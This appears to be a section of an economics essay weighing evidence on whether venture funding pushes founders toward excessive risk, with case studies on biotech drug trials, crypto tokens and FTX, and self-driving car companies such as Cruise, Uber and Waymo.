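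There is much weaker evidence that investors use this influence to make founders take more risk than they want. Broughman and Wansley's model shows how this could happen, but at Good Technology the chief executive wanted the gamble too. Neither the airline study nor the one on founder replacement measured whether failures and huge successes both became more common. The most cautious founders can stay in their jobs or turn down venture money, so selection probably explains a good part of the risk-taking, though how large a part is unknown.

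The airline routes could provide a sharper test. If the pressure comes from the way funds pay their GPs, a new direct flight should increase both failures and very large exits, especially when the GP's fund has not yet earned enough to pay carried interest. If investors mainly help companies do better, failures should fall whether or not the fund has reached that point.

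## Biotech and crypto: slow exits behind a regulator, fast exits without one

A biotech startup usually needs many years and a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug. A crypto startup can create a token that its founders and investors sell before the product works, often without any outside review. If a fund's ten-year deadline were the main reason startups gamble, biotech should have the worst excesses and crypto the fewest, because crypto investors can cash out much sooner. The two industries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the deadline's effect, but it helps distinguish harm to founders from harm to outsiders.

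### From the first trial to approval

A new drug goes through three phases of trials on people before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve it. Phase I mainly tests safety, usually on fewer than 30 people. Phase II tests both safety and effectiveness on up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III can involve thousands. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, cite average costs at large drug companies of $15.2 million for Phase I, $23.5 million for Phase II and $86.3 million for Phase III, in year-2000 dollars.

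Most drugs fail before approval. Conter and Ion (2025) found that 20.8% of drugs entering Phase I eventually won approval. Counting from preclinical work, the laboratory and animal tests done before human trials, the approval rate was 8.3% overall and 3.7% for cancer drugs.

Trials are also slow. Among the cancer drugs that Guedj and Scharfstein studied, Phase II began about two years after Phase I on average, and Phase III began a little over two years after that. A venture fund that backed a company at the start of Phase I, in the fund's third year, would be in its seventh or eighth year when Phase III began. It would probably have to sell its shares before anyone knew whether the drug would be approved.

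Many young biotech companies have only one or two drugs in development, and they often share the cost with a larger company. In a typical alliance, the larger company pays for trials in exchange for the right to sell the drug if it is approved. In Guedj and Scharfstein's sample, 62.5% of the young companies' drugs had some kind of alliance by Phase I. Contracts can also include milestone payments, due when a drug reaches an agreed stage. Nxera Pharma was due $8.6 million when a drug programme at Centessa, which Eli Lilly owns, advanced in late-stage development, according to The Biotech Times' *Nxera Pharma to receive $8.6m milestone from Lilly-owned Centessa* (2026).

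A company normally keeps a milestone payment even if the drug later fails, so these payments reduce its risk without an exit. But the money depends on the drug moving forward, which can give managers a reason to advance a drug they doubt.

### When a company has only one drug

Guedj and Scharfstein tested whether managers of young companies are too reluctant to give up on a drug. They followed 235 cancer drugs from publicly traded companies that entered Phase I between 1990 and 2002. Mature companies sponsored 139 of the drugs and early-stage companies sponsored 96. They counted a company as early-stage if its revenue was no more than $30 million, which usually meant it had no drug on the market.

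In their model, a manager continues to Phase II if

pX − I + b ≥ A.

Here p is the chance that Phase II succeeds, X is what the drug would then be worth, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. The extra term b, which shareholders would leave out, is the manager's private benefit from continuing, such as keeping a job that depends on the drug. The term can also stand for overoptimism.

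Suppose success would make the drug worth $200 million, the trial costs $23.5 million, and the company could sell the drug now for $5 million. Shareholders should want to continue only if the chance of success is above about 14%. A manager for whom continuing is worth an extra $10 million would go ahead at anything above about 9%. At a mature company, the executives deciding have other drugs, so they have less reason to favour any one of them.

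The early-stage companies advanced more drugs, and those drugs did worse afterwards. The table also splits these companies by whether they had at least $30 million in cash.

| | Mature | All early-stage | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 96 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Of those, entered Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 25.0% | 3.2% |
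| Share of all drugs that made both steps | 16% | 8% | 13% | 2% |

Tumours shrank in about 12% of patients in the mature companies' Phase II trials, 6% in the early-stage companies' trials, and 4% in trials by the early-stage companies with more cash. Of the drugs that entered Phase II within two years, the FDA had approved 28.6% of those from the mature companies and 8.5% of those from the early-stage ones.

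Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that the early-stage companies were accepting a lower chance of success in return for a larger payoff. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and controlling for novelty and market size hardly changed the results. The drugs that early-stage companies launched also sold less, averaging $12.7 million in their first year compared with $99.7 million for the mature companies' drugs. By the third year, the averages were $108.4 million and $204.3 million. Mature companies have larger sales forces, though, and the early-stage figures come from only seven drugs.

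Reluctance to stop can't be the whole explanation either. If the early-stage companies' drugs had been as good as the others, pushing more of them into Phase II would have added weak candidates without removing strong ones. At least as large a share of all their drugs should have reached Phase III, but only about half as large a share did. The companies may have started with weaker drugs or run their trials less well. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira had earlier found a similar pattern among small companies and attributed it to inexperience.

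Some of the companies may have been unable to pay for Phase III. Even $30 million, enough for a company to count as having more cash, would cover only about a third of the average cost. But lacking money for the next trial wouldn't explain why fewer patients' tumours shrank in the current one. Nor does inexperience obviously explain why the companies with more cash advanced the most drugs and had the worst results. Reluctance to stop fits that pattern better, because a company short of cash has to persuade someone else to pay for a weak drug. The evidence is thin in places. Only one of 31 drugs from the companies with more cash reached Phase III, and the gap in tumour response between mature and early-stage companies was not statistically significant before adjusting for the drugs' other characteristics.

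If Guedj and Scharfstein are right, it was the managers who wanted to gamble. That fits the older view of investors as a restraint on founders better than it fits Broughman and Wansley's theory.

Liquidation preferences can put even a cautious founder in this position. Suppose a company has $20 million left, all of which would go to its investors if it closed. It could instead spend the money on a trial with a 5% chance of producing a drug worth $200 million, an average return of only $10 million. The investors would usually rather close the company, but the trial would give the founder two more years of salary and a chance to become rich.

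All of these companies were already listed, so the study can't show what venture investors do. Guedj and Scharfstein left out 65 drugs from private companies, partly because they thought venture capital could make a company either less or more likely to advance a drug. Investors who pay in stages can refuse to fund an unpromising drug. But a young venture firm that needs an early stock-market listing might encourage a company to start Phase II, because companies with drugs in later trials are easier to list.

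### The research that companies don't do

A slow route to market can also stop companies from starting a project. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for missing research among cancer trials between 1973 and 2011. A trial usually has to show that a drug helps patients live longer, so it takes more time when the patients would survive for years anyway. A private company funded a three-year trial in advanced prostate cancer, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in early prostate cancer.

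The same pattern held across cancers. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10% of whom survived five years, compared with just over 6,000 for patients whose cancer had not spread, about 70% of whom did. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across individual cancers and stages, a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

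Early cancers might attract less research because they are harder to treat or because there is less demand for new drugs. To test these explanations, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and other blood cancers, for which the FDA often accepts evidence from blood tests instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Among these cancers, those with higher survival did not have fewer trials. When survival was short, so that blood tests saved little time, blood cancers and other cancers had about the same amount of research, which suggests that blood cancers are not just easier to study.

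Governments prefer quicker trials too, so the researchers also compared public and private funding. Research declined as patient survival time increased under both, but more steeply when companies were paying. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all received public funding.

Companies could be avoiding long trials because their managers or investors are impatient, or because patents run out. A US patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing, and drug companies nearly always file before human trials begin. If a drug takes t years to reach the market, the years of monopoly it can expect, discounted to today, are

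p × (d^t − d^20) / (1 − d),

where p is the chance of success and d is the value the company puts on a dollar received a year later. (In the full model, d also allows for the risk that a better drug comes along.)

With a patient company's d of 0.95, a certain success is worth about 10 years of monopoly profit if the trials take three years, and about 0.8 years if they take 18. With an impatient company's d of 0.9, the figures are about 6.1 and 0.3. Impatience makes the long trial even less attractive, but the patent term alone would deter most companies. The drug's value to society falls much less, by a little over half at a d of 0.95, because patients can keep using it after the patent ends.

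Budish and colleagues say that their results can't separate the effect of impatience from that of patents, and their data cover drug companies of all kinds. A venture fund's deadline may add to the impatience, but the study doesn't measure how much. The researchers estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because long delays in reaching the market discouraged research. This loss came from companies avoiding slow projects rather than taking reckless risks.

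### Putting many single-drug companies under one owner

Biotech investors have made closing a project less painful by putting projects in separate companies. The venture firm Medicxi formed Centessa in 2020 to combine companies from its own portfolio and that of another venture firm, Index Ventures. When Centessa (2021) raised $330 million by listing its shares, it owned ten companies developing 16 drug programmes. Each company worked on a single drug or biological mechanism, with a small team and few fixed costs.

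The founders kept a good deal of independence, but the parent company decided which programmes to fund and which to close. In exchange, founders received shares in the parent, so their wealth no longer depended on one drug.

Owning part of several companies instead of one can make a large difference to a founder. Suppose each of ten companies has an independent 10% chance of being worth $500 million and is otherwise worth nothing. A founder with 20% of one company has a 10% chance of receiving $100 million. A founder with 2% of all ten has a 65% chance of receiving something, and the average payoff is $10 million either way. For a founder with $0.5 million of other wealth and a relative risk aversion of 1, spreading the stake this way raises its certainty equivalent from about $0.35 million to about $4 million.

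Founders with such a small share of their own project might lose interest in it, so Centessa also promised them extra payments if their drug won approval or if the parent sold or licensed it. These payments restore some of the founders' reluctance to give up on a drug, but the founders no longer make the final decision.

L.E.K. Consulting describes the same advantage at BridgeBio and Roivant, two other biotech companies with many subsidiaries. The parent can end a failing programme more easily because each subsidiary is separate.

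In 2022, Centessa ended one of its most advanced programmes, the Phase III development of lixivaptan, a drug for kidney disease. Four years later, when it was concentrating on drugs for excessive daytime sleepiness, Eli Lilly agreed to buy it for $38 a share, almost twice its listing price, plus up to $9 a share if it met three milestones. Centessa put the total value at about $7.8 billion. Its history shows that investors can hold very risky projects without each founder having to bet everything on one of them. But one success doesn't prove that the structure works, and the prospectus describes what Medicxi intended, not how well the parent company chose between projects.

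A venture fund can also move money between companies that remain separate. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Taylor, Li and Liu, 2023) studied drug startups that shared a venture investor. When one startup fell behind another, the shared investor tended to hold back the lagging startup's projects, withhold money from it or redirect its research. The effect was stronger where research cost more, which suggests investors wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. It was also stronger where the startups' technologies were similar and competitors were few, which suggests investors wanted more market power for the surviving project.

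An earlier version of the study, by Li, Liu and Taylor, found that 39% of drug startups shared an investor with a close competitor, so the conflict is common. The published study concludes that society probably benefits overall. The founder of the lagging startup may not benefit, because the fund still owns part of the leader and the founder usually doesn't. The study is good evidence that investors can impose their wishes on founders, which is the argument's fifth premise. But the investors here use that power to stop a project, whereas in the argument they use it to demand a bigger gamble.

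### Whom drug approval protects

If a biotech company bets everything on one drug and the drug fails, the founder's shares may be worth nothing. But the FDA's approval process stops the company from selling the failed drug to the public, which limits the external tail risk of the gamble. The process doesn't reduce the founder's tail risk and may even increase it, because the company must spend tens of millions of dollars on trials before it can earn anything from sales.

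The protection is incomplete. Patients who join a trial take a risk before anyone knows whether the drug is safe or useful, and a manager who won't give up on a weak drug exposes more patients to that risk. Approved drugs can also have rare side effects that the trials were too small to detect. Still, a company that needs good trial results to make money usually has to find out whether its product works, even if its investors are in a hurry.

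Relaxing the rules can help patients as well as investors. Blood tests let companies finish leukaemia trials sooner, and Budish and colleagues believe the tests led to more research and better survival. The tests could help patients because they predict survival well. If a regulator accepted a measure that predicted survival poorly, companies could quickly make money from a drug that doesn't help anyone.

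### Selling tokens before there is a product

A crypto token is a digital unit that people can own and transfer on a blockchain, a record shared by many computers. In an initial coin offering, a startup sells tokens to pay for a service it has yet to build, often promising that customers will need the tokens to use it. Once an exchange lists the token, anyone holding it can sell, even if the service is still years away.

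For a founder, this can remove nearly all of the risk described in the earlier examples. Suppose a founder has tokens with a market value of $10 million and $0.5 million of other wealth. Within a year, the project will face a test that it has an even chance of passing. The tokens will be worth $20 million if it passes and nothing if it fails. A project that passes then has a 10% chance of making the tokens worth $200 million and will otherwise fail.

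The average value of the tokens is $10 million at every stage, but a risk-averse founder values them less the later they can be sold. With a risk aversion of 1, the tokens are worth $10 million to the founder if selling is allowed at once, about $2.7 million if it must wait for the test, and about $0.2 million if it must wait until the end.

A lock-up is a rule that makes holders wait before they can sell. Startups often combine it with vesting, in which founders and early investors receive their tokens, or the right to sell them, gradually over several years. A lock-up protects buyers by exposing the founder again to the tail risk that the token had removed. A founder who secretly knows that the project will fail the test can make $10 million without a lock-up and nothing with a one-year lock-up. However, an honest founder must also bear a risk they would rather sell. A holder may also be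 able to weaken a lock-up's effect by betting against the token on another exchange, which locks in today's price.

Tokens affect venture funds in a similar way. A fund that paid $2 million for tokens now worth $10 million could return five times its money to LPs long before its tenth year, so the deadline matters much less. But its GP would earn carried interest based on the sale price, whether or not the product ever worked. An investor who can sell next year has little reason to push for a dangerous ten-year plan, but would benefit from exciting news before the sale. A short lock-up can make this worse because everyone wants the price to be high on the day it ends.

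In *Initial Coin Offerings* (2020), Howell, Niessner and Yermack studied more than 1,500 token offerings that raised $12.9 billion in total. They measured success by whether the company survived and hired more people. Companies did better if they disclosed more information, showed signs of quality and made credible commitments to the project, such as through vesting. This suggests that buyers can learn something from a founder's willingness to wait, but it doesn't prove that lock-ups make projects succeed, because founders with good projects are more willing to lock up their tokens.

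The researchers also found that listing a token on an exchange led to more hiring later. They used a statistical method intended to separate the effect of listing from the quality of the company. This is evidence that early trading can help a company grow as well as help insiders sell. But a company can hire more people while those who bought its tokens lose money, and the number of employees doesn't show who bore the loss.

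### FTX and the investors who stayed off the board

The crypto exchange FTX is a well-known example of a venture-backed company that harmed outsiders. Sam Bankman-Fried started it in 2019, two years after founding the trading firm Alameda Research. Customers deposited money and tokens at FTX, and Alameda secretly spent billions of dollars in customer deposits on trading, investments and loan repayments. In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX went bankrupt.

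A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and found that customers had lost $8 billion, FTX's investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. The bankruptcy managers later recovered enough to repay customers what their accounts had been worth on the day FTX failed, though crypto prices had risen substantially by then.

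Broughman and Wansley point out that without board seats, FTX's venture investors, including Sequoia, did not know what was happening to customers' money. Investors had asked at least some of the right questions. Matt Huang of Paradigm testified that Bankman-Fried had resisted having investors on the board and had told him that Alameda got no preferential treatment on the exchange. Paradigm still invested $278 million. In fact, FTX's software let Alameda's account go below zero, which no ordinary customer's account could do.

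Sequoia told its LPs in a letter that it had researched FTX rigorously before investing. According to the letter, its main investment in FTX was $150 million, less than 3% of the fund's committed capital, and the same fund had about $7.5 billion in gains elsewhere, so the loss mattered little to the fund. A customer who kept their life savings at FTX had no other gains to offset the loss.

This makes weak oversight easier to understand. Dozens of investors each held a small part of FTX, so any one that investigated thoroughly would have paid the full cost and shared the benefit with the rest. They were also competing to invest in one of the fastest-growing companies in finance, and demanding a board seat might have lost them the deal. Broughman and Wansley would add that investors offer founders weak oversight, among other benefits, in return for taking risks.

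Nothing in the trial suggested that Bankman-Fried needed persuading to take large risks. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would play and keep playing. After ten rounds, the average number of worlds would be about 1.2, but the chance that any world survived would be about 0.1%. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he had told her he would take a similar bet on a coin toss.

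He said he planned to give his money away, so his second billion would do almost as much good as his first. That amounts to claiming a relative risk aversion close to zero. If he meant it, he didn't need early cash or protection against failure to accept a gamble that was good on average. By his own standards, the fourth premise, that variance hurts founders, wouldn't apply to him.

Selection therefore explains FTX better than pressure does. Sequoia clearly liked the scale of Bankman-Fried's ambition and published an admiring profile of him shortly before the collapse. But liking an ambitious founder is different from choosing one who would take customers' money, and no investor has been shown to have known that he was taking it.

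The timing and ownership also count against blaming the fund structure for the theft. According to trial testimony, FTX gave Alameda its special treatment in 2019, before the large funding rounds of 2021. Bankman-Fried owned about 90% of Alameda, and FTX's investors owned none of it. If Alameda's bets paid off, most of the profit would go to him, and if they failed, FTX would owe its customers money it didn't have, so even a GP who wanted maximum variance would have refused the arrangement.

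FTX's own token, FTT, made the gamble larger. The news site CoinDesk reported in November 2022 that FTT was the largest item on Alameda's balance sheet. Alameda could borrow against the token, which an affiliated company had created, without selling it. When confidence in FTX fell, the token lost most of its value just as lenders and customers wanted their money back.

FTX's venture investors might have caught the fraud if they had insisted on board seats, but a director sees mostly what the founder chooses to present. Customers needed someone independent to hold their deposits, or at least to check regularly that the money was still there. Such a check would have protected them regardless of Bankman-Fried's views on risk, much as a drug trial protects patients from a founder who is sure the drug works.

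## Autonomous vehicles: deployment pressure and public safety

Unlike patients in a drug trial, people crossing a street haven't agreed to take part in tests of self-driving cars. A self-driving car can take as long to develop as a drug and cost far more, and one error can kill somebody. If pressure from venture funds makes companies reckless, those that relied on venture money should have put self-driving cars on the road sooner, and hurt more people, than those with a wealthy parent company.

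Suppose a self-driving car company worth $5 billion can launch now or spend six more months testing. Launching now would add $100 million to its value, but also three percentage points to the chance of a crash that badly injures someone. If the company only had to pay the injured person $10 million, the extra risk would cost it $300,000 on average, so it would launch now. If regulators would also revoke its permit after such a crash, destroying the company, the extra risk would cost about $150 million on average, so it would wait.

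A company that will run out of cash in six months has little reason to delay a launch to protect its permit, because it will close anyway unless the launch brings in new money. The need for another funding round could therefore be more dangerous in this industry than in one where failure hurts only shareholders.

### Why carmakers and Alphabet paid

Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and by early 2020 investors had put more than $16 billion into the industry, according to *Moonshots* (Wansley, 2022). Wansley, who later co-wrote *Risk-Seeking Governance*, was general counsel of the self-driving startup nuTonomy from 2016 to 2019. He argues that the usual ten-year venture fund is a poor fit for such projects and that ordinary public companies struggle with them too.

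In one model, a manager chooses between a longer project, which the manager believes will eventually earn more, and a shorter one, which will look better when investors review progress halfway. If investors would probably cancel the longer project at the review, the manager picks the shorter one. Drug companies can overcome this problem by showing investors their trial results, but self-driving car companies have few results that outsiders can interpret.

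One possible measure for comparing companies is how often the person in a test car has to take over from the software. But that depends on where the car drives, and Wansley warns that ranking companies by it would reward them for accumulating easy miles, or for endangering people by leaving the software in control when that wasn't safe.

Large companies had their own reasons to fund autonomous vehicles. General Motors (GM) feared that driverless taxis, or robotaxis, would destroy its car sales business, so it invested partly as insurance. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned so much from its main business that shareholders tolerated expensive long shots. From 2018, several of these projects became what Wansley calls venture carveouts, which are private companies with one or two corporate parents, some outside investors, and employees who own shares in the project itself. The parents' commitment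 was supposed to assure outside investors that the project would survive a few bad years.

Carveouts, however, kept many features of a venture-backed startup. Investors paid in stages and sat on the board. At Cruise, GM's carveout, some investors also held liquidation preferences. Corporate and venture funding in this industry therefore differ only in degree.

### Cruise and the $1.35 billion milestone

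Cruise began as a venture-backed startup in San Francisco, and GM bought it for $581 million in 2016. In 2018, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion, with $900 million due at closing and $1.35 billion due when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial deployment, subject to regulatory approval (GM, 2018). GM added $1.1 billion and expected the money to get Cruise to large-scale commercial service starting in 2019. SoftBank and Cruise also agreed to wait seven years before either could seek another way to cash out (Fortune, 2018). The wait removed most of the usual pressure for an early exit, but the $1.35 billion payment directly rewarded putting cars on the road.

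SoftBank never paid the second part. According to Wansley, Cruise's managers determined in February 2022 that they had met the condition, which required only that Cruise be "reasonably likely to be ready" for driverless commercial service. Cruise had just opened free driverless rides to the public in San Francisco, but California would let it charge fares only with a safety driver in the car. Fortune (2022) treated the condition as met, while *GM Buys SoftBank's $2.1 Billion Stake in Cruise*, a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics, described it as not yet met.

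In March 2022, GM bought SoftBank's stake in Cruise for $2.1 billion and invested another $1.35 billion in the company, which GM (2022) described as "replacing" the fund's commitment. SoftBank had more than doubled its $900 million in under four years, a return of roughly 25% a year, and sold more than three years before the seven-year wait would have ended.

The milestone is weak evidence that funding pushed Cruise to deploy too early. The $1.35 billion was available from 2018, but Cruise took almost four years to qualify for it, long after GM had hoped to be running a large service. The money may have influenced when Cruise opened its driverless rides. But SoftBank had left and GM had paid the money a year and a half before a Cruise car badly injured a pedestrian.

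GM had meanwhile taken more control of Cruise. In December 2021, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, forced out Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, who wanted to focus on robotaxis and take Cruise public soon. Barra also wanted to use Cruise's technology in GM's own cars. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, returned as chief executive, and GM's buyout of SoftBank's stake ended talk of a listing and left GM with about 80% of the company. GM also began letting employees sell some of their shares regularly. Cruise expanded fastest after these changes, when it had less need to please outside investors.

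### The injury in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

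Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but that bad internet connections had interfered and the staff had not pointed out the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that Cruise had set out to mislead anyone. Because Cruise paid for the investigation, its milder conclusions warrant some caution. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

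The lawyers did not list investor pressure among the causes. Cruise was under other pressure, though, because it was competing with Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, for the same streets, and GM had told shareholders to expect $1 billion in revenue from Cruise in 2025. A target like that can rush a company as much as a venture fund's deadline can, but this one came from a carmaker with permanent capital rather than a general partner who had to wind up a fund.

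GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It publicly cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The injury probably contributed too, since Cruise had lost its permits and many of its executives because of it. GM moved the technical work to driver assistance for its own cars, which was much of what Barra had wanted three years earlier.

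### Uber and the death in Tempe

Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, called self-driving cars "existential" for the company. Uber was losing a lot of money, and its leaders thought replacing drivers with software would make rides profitable. In 2015, it hired about forty engineers from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics labs. On March 18, 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

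In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reported on the crash. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to reduce false alarms. It had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

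The board gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its drivers, and it traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed weak oversight by the state of Arizona. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one the previous autumn.

Google had already learned that people are bad at supervising a car that mostly drives itself. Wansley recounts that Google let employees use partly automated prototypes on public roads, and videos showed them napping and putting on make-up at up to 56 miles an hour. Google cancelled the experiment and decided to build only cars that need no driver. That decision would have been hard for a startup with eighteen months of cash, because it meant giving up a product that Google might have sold years sooner.

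At the time of the crash, Uber was funding the unit itself, largely with money from private investors. Uber is therefore the best case for the view that venture capital contributed to a death, because investors' money let an unprofitable company stake its future on a technology it was not managing safely. However, the official findings concern how Uber ran its tests and do not attribute its decisions to its investors.

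Outside investors first bought into the unit in April 2019, when Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank put in $1 billion. This was a little over a year after the death and seven months before the board announced its findings, so investors were evidently still willing to pay for the technology. Uber's public shareholders were less patient with the losses, and in 2020 Uber gave the startup Aurora the unit and $400 million in return for shares.

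### A careful startup and an impatient parent

Starsky Robotics, which depended on venture money, made trucks that drove themselves on highways and that people steered remotely at either end of the trip. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, explained why it failed in an essay, *The End of Starsky Robotics* (2020). From September 2017 to June 2019, he wrote, the company did little except safety engineering. It documented how the system could fail, built a backup, and repeatedly tested the truck until it failed. It then sent a truck down a Florida highway with nobody on board.

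According to Seltz-Axmacher, investors didn't see the value of this work. They could not check his estimate of the risk of a fatal accident, and competitors had worked on features that looked better in a demonstration, such as changing lanes. A funding round fell through in late 2019, and Starsky closed a few months later.

Seltz-Axmacher is not a neutral witness to why investors turned him down. He also blamed bad timing, slow progress in machine learning, and investors' dislike of a business that had to operate its own trucks, any of which could have caused a company with no interest in safety to fail. But if he is even partly right about safety, staged financing can make an industry less careful without changing any founder's mind. Careful companies spend their money on work that investors can't judge, fail to raise the next round and close, while companies with better demonstrations survive.

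Argo AI had richer backers in Ford, which committed $1 billion in 2017, and Volkswagen, which later agreed to contribute $2.6 billion in a deal that valued Argo at about $7.5 billion. The two carmakers closed Argo in October 2022. It had never managed to raise money from private investors, and Ford's finance chief told analysts that revenue was still far off after more than five years. A venture fund that invested when Ford did could have waited several years longer. Wansley had expected corporate parents to be more patient than financial investors, and Argo is a clear exception.

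### Waymo's money and its safety record

Waymo comes closest to what Wansley had in mind. Alphabet and its predecessor funded it entirely for about a decade, and it opened driverless rides to the public only in 2020, eleven years after the project began. Waymo raised $3.2 billion that year and $2.5 billion the next, from outside investors as well as Alphabet. Wansley cites anonymous sources who said that the outside investors had urged Waymo to extend its tests from the Phoenix suburbs to San Francisco, where it might build a real business. He considers this good advice, and it may have been, but it was also pressure to test the cars where driving is harder.

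Waymo now raises money on a scale that few startups can match. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a $126 billion valuation and took out its first loan, for $5 billion, in October (Browning, 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*). The lenders, led by Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street, charged 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*), and that margin alone comes to more than $260 million a year. By early December, Waymo was in preliminary talks about a sale of roughly $500 million of employees' shares at a valuation of about $140 billion (CFi.CN, 2026, *Waymo估值升至1400亿美元 自动驾驶龙头获资本青睐*).

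Waymo still needs that money. Alphabet's Other Bets, the division that includes Waymo and other projects, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). These are not Waymo's own results, but they suggest that it will depend on its owners' patience for some time.

Waymo's robotaxi service has grown quickly. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It added a fifteenth that month. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a record of about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, based on data that Waymo must give the state's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state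 in the third quarter, nearly half of them with no passenger.

The same filings list 201 collisions in the quarter, or 6.0 per million miles. The previous quarter had 291 over fewer miles, or about 10.3 per million. Collisions per ride also fell by 29%, so the extra empty driving doesn't explain the improvement. The commission counts any contact, however slight, and these figures alone can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

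The main evidence comparing driverless cars with human drivers comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar streets. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The gap is large enough that moderate errors in the human estimates wouldn't reverse it. Deaths are much harder to compare because they are rare. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so an equally safe fleet would average 0.4 deaths over 33.3 million miles and have about a 67% chance of none.

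Kusano and colleagues studied ordinary streets, but Waymo's worst problems in 2026 have been on freeways. It stopped freeway rides in May after cars drove into closed construction zones. In June, it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to update their software after more than a dozen such incidents (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). Some of the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

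Waymo resumed freeway driving at the end of July. In late October, it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Three weeks later, California banned it from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars still had difficulty with construction zones and emergency vehicles (Anderson, 2026, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*).

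Waymo then issued two more recalls on the same day, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for vehicles driving into closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police used hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide when only one state had required it to. But it had returned to the freeways after the June recall without solving the problem, and it acted the second time only after a regulator did. Regulation was still necessary even though Waymo had a very patient owner.

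### Did patient money buy caution?

The five companies don't sort neatly by who paid for them.

| Company | Who paid | How it approached deployment | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starsky | Venture investors | Spent almost two years mainly on safety before its unmanned highway test | Closed in 2020 |
| Uber's unit | Uber, joined by outside investors in 2019 | Cut its test crews from two people to one | Went to Aurora in 2020 |
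| Argo | Ford and Volkswagen | Had not built a commercial driverless service after five years | Closed in 2022 |
| Cruise | GM, with SoftBank until 2022 and other investors | Opened driverless rides in 2022, then expanded fast | Robotaxi business ended in 2024 |
| Waymo | Alphabet alone until 2020, then outside investors too | Developed for eleven years before public driverless rides | Operates in 15 US cities |

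Alphabet's money let Waymo be cautious, most clearly when Google decided early on to drop partly automated cars. GM's money did not have the same effect at Cruise, and the company that was most careful relative to its means may have been the one that depended on successive funding rounds. In theory, a company is most dangerous when it must launch or close, but neither Uber nor Cruise was about to run out of cash when its car hit a pedestrian. Fear of losing to a rival and bad management both fit the two companies better.

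Five companies are too few to separate these causes. Alphabet had some of the best engineers as well as the most money, and a company that is ahead can more easily wait. The companies also drove very different distances, so a careful one with a large fleet could have more accidents than a careless one with a few cars. Chance matters too, since Cruise's car would not have dragged the pedestrian if a human driver hadn't hit her first.

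The founders' losses also had little to do with the danger to the public. Seltz-Axmacher lost his company after putting safety first, while Vogt had sold Cruise to GM seven years before the injury in San Francisco.

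## AI startups: where the argument fits and where it does not

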